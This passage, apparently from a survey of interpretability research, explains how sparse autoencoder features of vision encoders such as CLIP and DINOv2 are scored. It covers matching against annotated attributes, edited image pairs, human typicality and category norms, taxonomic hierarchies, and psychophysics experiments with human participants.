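Klotz and colleagues apply this kind of test to SAEs. They use CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. Their SAEs have between 128 and 4,096 features and are trained on the single vector that CLIP or DINOv2 produces for a whole picture. The test therefore checks whether a feature is active on the right pictures, but not where in each picture it responds.

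Each feature becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every picture on which its activation is above zero. Precision $P$ is the share of these active pictures that have the attribute. Recall $R$ is the share of pictures with the attribute on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A labeler who looks only at top-activating images checks precision but not recall. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both describe every picture that activates it, so both have perfect precision. But "animal" has lower recall because the neuron is inactive on half of the six animal pictures, so its F1 is 0.67, compared with 1 for "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall because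 they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron.) They also tested 18 metrics by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or adding as many false ones. F1 and IoU, which always rank matches in the same order, were among only five metrics whose scores reliably got worse in both cases.

### Combining several features

One attribute can be split across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also look for small groups of features that match it together. A group counts as active when at least one of its members is, which is a logical OR. Suppose there are eight pictures, and the first four show a striped breast:

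| | Pictures 1–8 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 11110000 | | | |
| Feature A | 11000000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Feature B | 00110100 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 11110100 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Trying every possible group would take too long, so the procedure is greedy:

1. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, here A.
2. It removes the pictures that A has covered from the target, which leaves 00110000.
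3. It picks the feature that best matches what is left. B does so, while a copy of A would score zero.
4. It keeps B because the F1 of the whole group rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The procedure stops when a new feature no longer raises this score, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

Picking the feature with the highest F1 at each step can be a mistake. Suppose there is also a feature C with the pattern 11111100. Its F1 is 0.80, higher than A's, so the procedure would start with C. C covers all four striped birds, which leaves nothing for a second feature to add, and no later feature can remove its two false alarms. The group stays at 0.80. Klotz and colleagues therefore prefer to pick features by a score that gives precision more weight:

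$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

On this score, A gets 0.83 and C gets 0.71, so the procedure starts with A. Adding B raises the score to 0.89. Groups matched the annotations better than single features for every type of SAE tested. When groups could have up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

Turning activations into ones and zeros discards their strength, so a feature that is barely active counts as much as one that is strongly active. Klotz and colleagues do this on purpose, because they think a feature that means one thing when weak and another when strong should score badly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that metrics that keep the strengths do somewhat better at identifying neurons whose function is known. But when Klotz and colleagues tried a greedy procedure that uses strengths, it barely beat an untrained SAE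 on the bird attributes. The results may differ because SAE features are exactly zero on most pictures, which gives them a natural threshold that ordinary neurons lack.

### Chance matches

A feature active on all eight pictures carries no information about stripes, but it has the same F1 as feature A, 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little unless we know what F1 an uninformative feature would get.

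The score of a meaningless dictionary also depends on its size, because the procedure searches for the best match. Suppose each feature is on or off at random, with equal probability, for each of the eight pictures. Each feature then has a 1 in 256 chance of reproducing the attribute exactly. At least one match has a 39% chance of occurring among 128 random features and is almost certain among 4,096. With thousands of pictures, a perfect match by luck is practically impossible, but the best match still tends to improve as the number of random features grows.

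Klotz and colleagues measured this effect using untrained SAEs with random weights. Their matching score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 features, for both encoders and both collections. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE from that of a trained SAE of the same size. For example, if a larger dictionary raises the trained score from 0.30 to 0.36 and the untrained score from 0.10 to 0.20, the adjusted score falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

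The subtraction removes more than chance matches, because an untrained SAE still receives vectors from a trained encoder, and even its random directions can respond to real differences between pictures. The remaining difference estimates what training the SAE adds, but only roughly, because chance matches also depend on how often features are active, which training can change.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a harder control. They trained SAEs on language models while keeping either the dictionary's directions or the encoder weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on automatically rated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Klotz and colleagues did not include such a control, so their comparison can show that training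 an SAE improves the match, but not that the improvement depends on finding the right directions.

### Editing one thing in a picture

A feature can match an attribute because it responds to something else that usually appears with that attribute, as in the earlier example of animals and blurred backgrounds. Klotz and colleagues test for this with pairs of pictures that are meant to differ in only one respect.

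To make the bird pairs, called synCUB, an image generator edited one photograph to show an attribute from a second photograph. For example, it changed a plain breast to a spotted one, and had to preserve the bird's identity, its pose and the background. This produced 2,933 usable pairs covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, the generator removed all instances of one kind of object, such as the cars in a street, which gave 2,534 pairs. The pairs don't include additions because many would look absurd, such as a car in place of a dining table.

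The test uses the groups of features already matched on the original photographs. Each edit can switch a group on (+1), switch it off (−1) or leave it unchanged (0). Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for groups matched to the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for groups matched to the removed one. The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

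For example, suppose ten edits turn plain breasts into striped ones. The "striped" group switches on in six pairs and off in one, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. The "plain" group switches off in four and never switches on, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.4. The score is 0.9 out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, where objects only disappear, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero and the maximum score is 1.

False alarms lower this score too. If a "striped" feature is already active on the plain-breasted bird, adding stripes can't switch it on. The score also doesn't measure changes in strength, so a feature that was slightly active before the edit counts as unchanged even if it becomes ten times as active.

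### Trained, untrained and random features

When Klotz and colleagues replaced the SAEs trained on CLIP with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching score dropped clearly on both collections, and the perturbation score dropped almost to zero. Trained features therefore correspond to annotated attributes and objects in a way that random ones don't.

Three metrics from earlier research did much worse at telling the conditions apart:

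- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, hardly changed on either collection.
- A score based on predicting attributes from features (FMS) had the same problem on the birds, though not on COCO.
- A score for whether pictures keep the same nearest neighbours after passing through the SAE (CKNNA) was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This may be because random projections can preserve distances between pictures well without isolating any concept.

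The first two comparisons are somewhat unfair because Klotz and colleagues averaged over whole dictionaries, while these metrics were designed for individual features. Still, a good average on them is poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Klotz and colleagues also trained a supervised probe for each attribute, a logistic regression that predicts the annotation directly from the encoder's vector. All types of SAE scored well below the probes, so the encoder's vectors contain more information about the attributes than the matched features do. The probes have an advantage because they learn from the annotations and can give every number in the vector its own weight. Still, someone who reads only the features will miss distinctions that the encoder makes.

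### When matching improves and the perturbation score falls

With CLIP and the bird photographs, the adjusted matching score of TopK SAEs rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, the perturbation score declined for three of them. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, kept improving up to 2,048 features but had lower scores overall.

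One possible explanation is that large dictionaries have room for features that correlate with an attribute without representing it. Suppose that only two species in a collection have striped breasts, and that the dictionary has a feature for each species. The OR of the two features matches "striped breast" perfectly, with an F1 of 1. But if an editor paints stripes on the breast of a third species, neither feature activates, and the perturbation score is zero.

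Klotz and colleagues found a milder case of this in one of their larger COCO dictionaries. The four images that most strongly activated the feature matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis, so it might well stay active if the ball were removed from a picture of a tennis court.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that the two scores largely agree and that dictionaries of moderate size are best. On the bird data, SAEs with higher matching scores did tend to have higher perturbation scores, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero for groups and negative for single features. Whether moderate sizes are best also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, the perturbation score fell much less in large dictionaries, and for the nested design it was highest at the largest sizes.

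The small amount of training data may also have contributed. The bird SAEs learned from only about 6,000 photographs, so the largest dictionary had two features for every three pictures. For two SAE types, the error in reconstructing vectors of new bird pictures grew with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because on COCO the reconstruction kept improving while the perturbation score fell. Researchers often train much larger dictionaries on far more data, and these results don't show how well those dictionaries would perform.

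Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on DINOv3's representations of ImageNet patches. They compared the features with labelled regions from another dataset, ADE20K, using average precision, which is high when a feature's activations rank patches of an object above all others. For 58% of the labelled classes, their best sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3. The figure was 26% for a basic SAE, 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for k-means clustering of the patches.

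The clustering result also shows how misleading top images can be. Of the 16 patches that best fitted each cluster, 80% came from the right class, compared with 75% for the basic SAE's top patches. But over all patches, the clusters' mean average precision was only 0.03, against 0.22 for the SAE. Beattie and colleagues did not edit any pictures, so their larger dictionaries might still contain many features like the tennis one.

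### What annotations get wrong or leave out

All of these scores rely on annotations to record what people see. But according to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one non-expert crowdworker supplied each CUB annotation, and some called a belly red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Researchers often replace these labels with the majority label for the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that the two kinds of label agree only 82–84% of the time, even after removing annotations marked as uncertain. A major reason is that the relevant body part is often hidden. The usual cleaning also drops many rare attributes, but in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), annotators who could express degrees of certainty gave substantial weight to attributes it removes.

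Even a few labeling errors can have a large effect on F1 when an attribute is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have striped breasts. Annotators overlook 20 of them and mark 20 plain birds as striped, so 96% of their labels are correct. A feature that detects stripes perfectly would still get an F1 of only 0.80. Klotz and colleagues found one such mistake among the top images for "striped breast", where a bird clearly had stripes but was not labeled as striped. Comparing SAEs with supervised probes is fairer than comparing them with a perfect score, because the same faulty labels also count against the probes.

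Some low scores do reflect what the features respond to. The features matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent the colour without its location. Features also tend to match rare concepts less well. None of the top images for "purple underparts" showed that attribute, and Beattie and colleagues found that common parts of fish were easier to recover than rare ones.

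The matching score is an average over annotated attributes, so features that match none of them don't change it, whether they are meaningful or noise. With 312 bird attributes and at most three features for each, the procedure can use no more than 936 features, which leaves at least 77% of a 4,096-feature dictionary unexamined. On COCO, with 80 objects, the figure is at least 94%.

Many features track things that annotators rarely list. In a small user study by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants recognised the two features used as "branches" and "water", which are not attributes of a bird. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features for depth cues, lighting and motion blur in a DINOv2 dictionary. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes other features, specific to DINOv2, that respond to objects at varying depths or to ground sloping uphill in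 the background.

A program can also match a feature for something unannotated with the wrong attribute, which is a form of labeler projection. If most ducks in a collection are swimming and water isn't annotated, a "water" feature will match "duck-like shape" quite well. If an editor then changes the bird's shape, the feature stays active and gets a poor perturbation score. That score correctly rejects the name, but it doesn't show that the feature lacks a clear meaning.

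Comparing a feature with labels for whole pictures can also miss where in the picture it responds. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on a particular object. Suppose one of these is active only in pictures that contain a rabbit, on the grass around the rabbit. It would be a perfect rabbit feature when compared with labels for whole pictures, but it would have no overlap with rabbits in Bau and colleagues' labelled regions.

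### What an edit changes besides its target

The perturbation score assumes that an edit changes only the intended attribute. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag suspicious pairs and then reviewed many pairs by hand. On COCO, they kept only pairs that a person had approved. They rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still there. On the birds, they reviewed only the flagged pairs. In a later blind check, they rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged pairs still in the collection may be faulty.

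A person can approve an edited picture that an encoder still represents differently from ordinary photographs. When Klotz and colleagues ran their classifiers on the edited pictures, F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.42 for birds and from 0.63 to 0.42 for COCO. They attribute the drop to the edited pictures differing from ordinary photographs. Removing a car can also change the shadows, and the generator has to fill in whatever was behind it.

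The bird score partly protects against such side effects. If generated pictures tend to switch features on regardless of the edit, both $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ rise, and the subtraction cancels the shared part. The COCO score has only the removal term, so it would rise if editing generally made features less active. The untrained SAE's features scored close to zero on the same pairs, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind.

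Klotz and colleagues also counted how often an edit switched a group matched to an attribute that the edit should not have changed. The rate was about 12% on COCO and 21% on the birds. They consider these rates low, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the perturbation score, but the rate on the birds is not negligible. Faulty edits could cause some of these switches, and so could features that several attributes share. For example, if "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" both rely on a general "yellow" feature, painting the throat yellow can switch on the group for the crown.

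## Do features follow typicality and the nesting of human categories?

People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but an annotation such as "bird" applies equally to both. People also disagree about whether some things belong to a category at all, and they usually call a poodle a dog, although "poodle" and "mammal" are just as correct. Psychologists record such judgments in collections called category norms, which researchers can compare with a feature's activations.

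### What category norms record

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how well various items represent their category, a property called typicality. For *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) collected typicality data for the objects used in the odd-one-out experiments. They defined 53 categories covering 1,448 of the 1,854 objects. In each trial, a participant saw the names of a category and eight of its members, and sorted the members by typicality. The instructions described a more typical member as one that more people would mention first. Participants could set aside words they didn't know, because people otherwise rate unfamiliar things as less typical.

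The resulting scores are very consistent. When Stoinski and colleagues repeatedly split the answers in half at random, the two halves correlated at 0.97 on average. Correlations with three other collections of typicality ratings were lower, at 0.72, 0.74 and 0.88. A feature that correlated at 0.8 with one collection would therefore agree with it about as well as another group of people does. But these participants sorted words, while features respond to photographs, so researchers have to average a feature's responses over many pictures of ducks to get its score for "duck". Some of those pictures show an unusual duck or a duck from an unusual angle.

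Norms also differ on which items belong to a category. THINGS contains 31 objects that are furniture in Rosch's data, but Stoinski and colleagues count only 15 of them as furniture. The objects they leave out include stoves, clocks, vases and ashtrays. Agreement was better for fruit, at 28 of 34. Rosch's broader lists also include the bat as a bird and the horse and camel as vehicles. A feature that seems to put a category boundary in the wrong place may therefore match the judgments of a different group of people.

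People also prefer to name objects at a middle level, which psychologists call the basic level. Most people say "dog" rather than "mammal" or "poodle", though experts often prefer more specific names. THINGS leaves out "robin", for example, because people kept calling the pictures "bird".

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that two models that answer questions about images also tend to use basic-level names. The models learned these names from text that people wrote, so the result doesn't show that features inside a vision encoder favor the same level.

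### Order, border and nesting need separate tests

Suppose a labeler has named a feature "bird". We show it five birds and an aeroplane:

| Picture | People's rank | Activation | Feature's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Pigeon | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Duck | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ostrich | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Penguin | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Aeroplane | not a bird | 6 | |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of bird $i$, and $n$ is the number of birds, then

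$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The formula leaves out the aeroplane, so the result looks like a good match even though the feature fires more on the aeroplane than on the duck, the ostrich or the penguin. This may be because the feature responds to wings against the sky. A threshold high enough to exclude the aeroplane would also exclude those three birds.

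Conversely, a feature with an activation of exactly 1 on every bird and 0 on everything else would separate birds from non-birds perfectly but would not show which birds are more typical. Researchers therefore need separate tests for typicality within a category and for the category's border.

Five birds are also too few. Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so if 4,096 features ranked the birds at random, about 273 would reach that level. A fair test would choose the "bird" feature using some birds and then check how it ranks others.

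Nesting needs a separate test because it concerns two features at once. If "bird" is a kind of "animal" for the model, the "animal" feature should be active wherever the "bird" feature is, but not the other way round.

### Comparisons with typicality ratings

Theory gives some reason to expect features to follow typicality. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses a simplified network that learns which properties each item has. After training, the network has a direction for each distinction between categories, and the paper defines an item's typicality as its position along that direction. If an encoder worked the same way and a dictionary recovered the direction, the feature would be stronger on more typical members of the category.

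Older studies compared typicality with the behavior of whole networks. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) lists a 2015 paper by Lake and colleagues, which reported that deep networks predict people's typicality ratings for images. In *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, Vidal Pino (2021) still thought that machines failed to capture differences between members of the same category.

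Results for language models were mixed too. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found only a moderate influence of typicality. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that, for nearly all categories, the probabilities models give to the category correlate with the item's typicality. But none of these results concerns single features.

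As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a vision encoder's SAE features with either typicality ratings or lists of properties that people name. The closest study is about language models. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave a model sentences such as "This is a robin" and recorded which SAE features were active on the last noun. They did the same for the category's name, then divided the number of features the two words shared by the number active for either word. If each word activates 40 features and they share 10, the overlap is 10/70, or 0.14.

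If the features followed typicality, "robin" would share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does. But for most categories, the rank correlation between feature overlap and human typicality was close to zero. The overlap rankings agreed better with rankings based on similarities between the model's original vectors, which also don't follow human typicality, so the mismatch may not come from the SAE.

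This test would also miss the kind of feature the theory predicts, because Bolik and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off. A "bird" feature with an activation of 9 for "robin" and 2 for "penguin" would follow typicality but contribute equally to both overlaps.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, did use the THINGSplus categories with SAE features, again from a language model. They matched the categories to automatically written descriptions of the features, not to the features' activations. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. Such a search tests the descriptions, so its results include any meaning the labeler projected onto the features.

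### Comparisons with property norms

Property norms record what people write when asked to describe a thing, for example, that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower. The best-known set, by McRae and colleagues, covers 541 objects and 2,526 properties. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) counts 7,259 object-property pairs in it, so people named about 13 properties per object and left more than 99% of the possible pairs empty.

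Many of these gaps don't mean the property is absent. For example, people wrote that a tiger has teeth but not that a cat does. As *Feature2Vec* (2019) points out, a model that predicts a property missing from the norms isn't necessarily wrong. *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022) found that a language model lists many more properties per object than people do. Binder and colleagues avoided most gaps in their set by having people rate every word on the same 65 attributes, such as brightness or pain.

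Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, used property norms to test vision encoders. They reduced McRae's properties to 278 and used GPT-4o to label each of the 1,854 THINGS objects with the properties that apply to it. This raised the number of objects that "taste good" from 28 to 335. For each encoder, they averaged the vectors of each object's photographs, trained a linear classifier for each property, and tested it on new objects.

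The classifiers scored 44.5 with DINOv2, 48.4 with CLIP and 50.1 with SigLIP, on a scale where 0 is chance and higher is better. They scored 15.4 with an untrained SigLIP, so a network with random weights already supports some of these predictions. The language model Gemma scored 49.8 from words alone.

The trained encoders did well even on properties that aren't visible, such as taste. Oneata and colleagues warn that the classifiers may have learned something else, such as recognising food by its appearance, since everything that tastes good is food. Consistent with this, CLIP tended to score higher on properties whose objects fell more into a single broad category (a correlation of 0.59). *Prediction is not Explanation* reports a related problem with Binder's ratings, where even nonsensical values can be surprisingly easy to predict.

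Like the supervised probes for bird attributes, these classifiers use the whole vector, so they can't show whether an encoder has a single feature for "tastes good". Sparse vectors don't solve this problem. In *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018), sparse and dense vectors learned from the same data predicted properties about equally well, but the classifiers still used whole vectors.

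### How sparsity breaks up nested categories

An SAE can lack a feature for a broad category even when the encoder represents that category. One cause is feature splitting, in which a "dog" feature may be replaced by separate features for poodles, retrievers and terriers as the dictionary grows, until no single feature covers all dogs. Combining features, as Klotz and colleagues did for bird attributes, can still recover the category, but a broad category may require dozens of features.

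Another way is feature absorption, the earlier case of an "animal" feature that stays silent on dogs because a "dog" feature covers them. The sparsity of an SAE rewards this. Suppose an encoder represents animals by a direction $a$ and adds a perpendicular direction $d$ if the animal is a dog. Both have length 1. A cat's vector is then $a$, and a dog's is $a + d$. Compare two dictionaries:

- With the features $a$ and $d$, a dog needs two features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2.
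- With the features $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$, a dog needs only the latter, at strength 1.41.

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, but training favors the one with the combined feature because it uses fewer features and a lower total strength. To keep the feature $a$ off for dogs, the SAE's encoder can take the dot product of each vector with $a - d$, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

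A labeler who looked at the top images for $a$ would see cats, horses and fish and name the feature "animal". If 40 of 100 animal pictures show dogs, the feature misses all 40. Its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75, even though the encoder represents every dog as an animal.

Absorption could also distort a test of typicality. A dictionary is more likely to have separate features for common birds than for rare ones. If those features absorb the common birds, the "bird" feature would fire mostly on unusual birds, the reverse of the human order. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in vision encoders. If it does, a poor correlation with typicality could come from the dictionary alone.

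Matryoshka SAEs should reduce absorption because their dictionaries are nested. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the vector alone, and requires the same of each larger group that contains them. The smallest group has too few features to include one for "dog", so its "animal" feature has to be active on dogs too.

Features also disappear for reasons other than absorption. Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on the noun in phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of them, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The trend was similar for Matryoshka SAEs, so absorption is probably not the main cause. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable because a new feature can become active only by displacing another.

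### DINOv2 features and the WordNet tree

Two studies have directly compared vision features with nested categories. One of the two hierarchies they use is WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns from general to specific. It includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The Pembroke corgi, for example, is a kind of corgi, which is a kind of dog.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the class token of each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes on the list:

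$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{classes in the smallest shared category}}$$

In layer 24, for example, one feature was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, so its coverage was 0.12.

Coverage drops sharply for some errors but doesn't detect others. A feature active on all 59 bird classes has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on one butterfly class, the smallest shared category becomes "animal", which has roughly 400 classes, and coverage drops to 0.15. But a feature active on only one class always has a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues also measured how many steps up the tree the shared category lies.

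Features for broader categories appeared mainly in late layers. In layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. In layer 36, 90 features were active on several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion mentions stronger alignment in early layers, but its own results point the other way.)

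In a follow-up, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared the features of all 40 layers with two controls:

| | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |
| Random directions | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| DINOv2's own neurons | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

The SAE features clearly capture something that random directions don't. But only about one feature in a thousand passed, and even in layer 36 the 90 that did make up less than 1% of the dictionary. Other features may still follow the hierarchy, since a single stray class can ruin a feature's coverage. Some of the features that passed also had an easy test. ImageNet has only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a "whale" feature needs to get just two classes right. The table counts features, not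 categories, so we can't tell how much of the WordNet tree they cover.

### CLIP features and the iNaturalist taxonomy

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used the biological taxonomy of iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features. They chose these sizes to correspond to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the taxonomy.

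To measure how specific a feature is, they took its 16 top-activating images and found the lowest shared ancestor of every pair. An average depth of 2 means that the species typically share a phylum but belong to different classes. If the SAE's levels reproduced the taxonomy, the depths would be roughly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The averages were:

| Level of the SAE | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
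| Average depth | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with level and that the SAE's hierarchy "can be aligned" with the human one. In one version of their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the two "align well". The rank correlation is 0.9, since only the first two levels are out of order. But depth rises by just 0.7 from the first level to the last, whereas a full match would give about 4. The three features at the first level, which should be the most general, are also more specific than those at the second.

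Using only top images probably makes broad features look more specific than they are. A "plant" feature whose 16 strongest images all show ferns would seem to be a "fern" feature. The SAE's design also accounts for part of the trend, because a Matryoshka SAE has to put widely useful features in its early groups. Some order from general to specific would probably appear even if the encoder didn't organise species into a hierarchy. A comparison with an untrained encoder could show how much of the trend this explains, but the paper doesn't include one.

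### Is an expert taxonomy a human visual category?

Biologists group species by descent and WordNet groups nouns by meaning, but neither system is designed to describe which things people see as belonging together. Olson and colleagues' feature for sharks and rays gets a perfect score because biologists have a name for that group, "elasmobranchs", though few other people know it. A feature for large grey animals in water would group whales with sharks. Many people would recognise that group at once, but the feature's coverage would be very low because whales are mammals and sharks are fish.

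The human norms differ from the taxonomies in similar ways. In one of the collections that Stoinski and colleagues compared with their own, people class spiders, slugs and snails as insects. A feature that is active on beetles, spiders and snails would fail a test against iNaturalist but match this human category well. Everyday categories also overlap in ways that a tree of species doesn't allow. Of the objects in THINGSplus, 664 belong to more than one category, and the chainsaw belongs to six.

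Matching an expert taxonomy is therefore evidence that features capture real regularities among species or objects, but weaker evidence that they match human categories. Olson and colleagues suggest using taxonomies from studies of human perception. The THINGSplus categories are one option, since they come with photographs and typicality scores.

Neither study tested for a basic level. Researchers could do so by finding the best feature for each category in many triples like "mammal", "dog" and "poodle", then checking whether the middle category usually has the closest match. The result would depend heavily on the training images. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, so an SAE trained on ImageNet is unusually likely to learn features for breeds.

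## Can people recognise what makes a feature respond?

In psychophysical experiments, researchers show people images that activate a feature and check whether they can tell which new images will activate it too. Nobody has to put the pattern into words, so the test also works for patterns that have no common name. Annotations and taxonomies test a feature only against categories that someone has already listed.

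### The forced-choice experiment

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the experiment to evaluate synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They wanted to know whether these images explain a unit better than ordinary photographs do. They took units from InceptionV1, the classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. A trial works like this:

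1. The researchers rank 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activate the unit.
2. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it very weakly.
3. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant picks the photograph that they think also activates the unit strongly, and says how confident they are.
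5. The screen shows the correct answer.

The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. The number of references mattered more, with accuracy rising from 73% with a single strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

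Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images help. The two new photographs come from opposite extremes of the ranking, so a high score is little evidence of how well people would do with the images in between.

### Larger networks were no easier to read

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the experiment on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

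Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to recognise. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer ones beat InceptionV1. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant and were smaller than the ten percentage points that Zimmermann and colleagues had decided would matter in practice. Units were also no easier to recognise in networks that classified images better or whose decisions were more like people's.

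They then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme new photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so roughly 12,800 of them activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy still dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy with extreme photographs were not necessarily easy with these.

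The harder test would be unfair if the images that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate group with its own pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth peak in each, with no separate group at the top. This doesn't fully rule out separate groups, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also show a single peak if the two kinds of image activate it to overlapping degrees. In either case, someone who has seen only the top images can't reliably predict how the unit responds to images that activate it less.

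### Neurons against dictionary elements

If networks store their features in superposition, people may have struggled in these experiments because the single neurons they were shown mix several patterns, and learned directions might be easier to recognise. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had reported that directions in convolutional networks were easier to interpret than neurons, using an automatic measure that agreed with human judgments of neurons.

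Colin and colleagues tested this on people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which they first posted in 2024 and revised in March 2026. They recruited 481 participants, who gave 16,835 responses, and analysed the 392 who passed their checks. The networks were ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary elements, the directions that non-negative matrix factorisation finds. To make the comparison fair, Colin and colleagues matched each of 80 neurons per network with one element:

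1. They found the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. They factorised the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these images into ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.
4. They ranked the same pool of 2,900 images twice, once by the neuron and once by the direction, and drew the images for the trials from these rankings.

For the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, the factorisation might produce one direction for each, and participants would then see whichever was more common.

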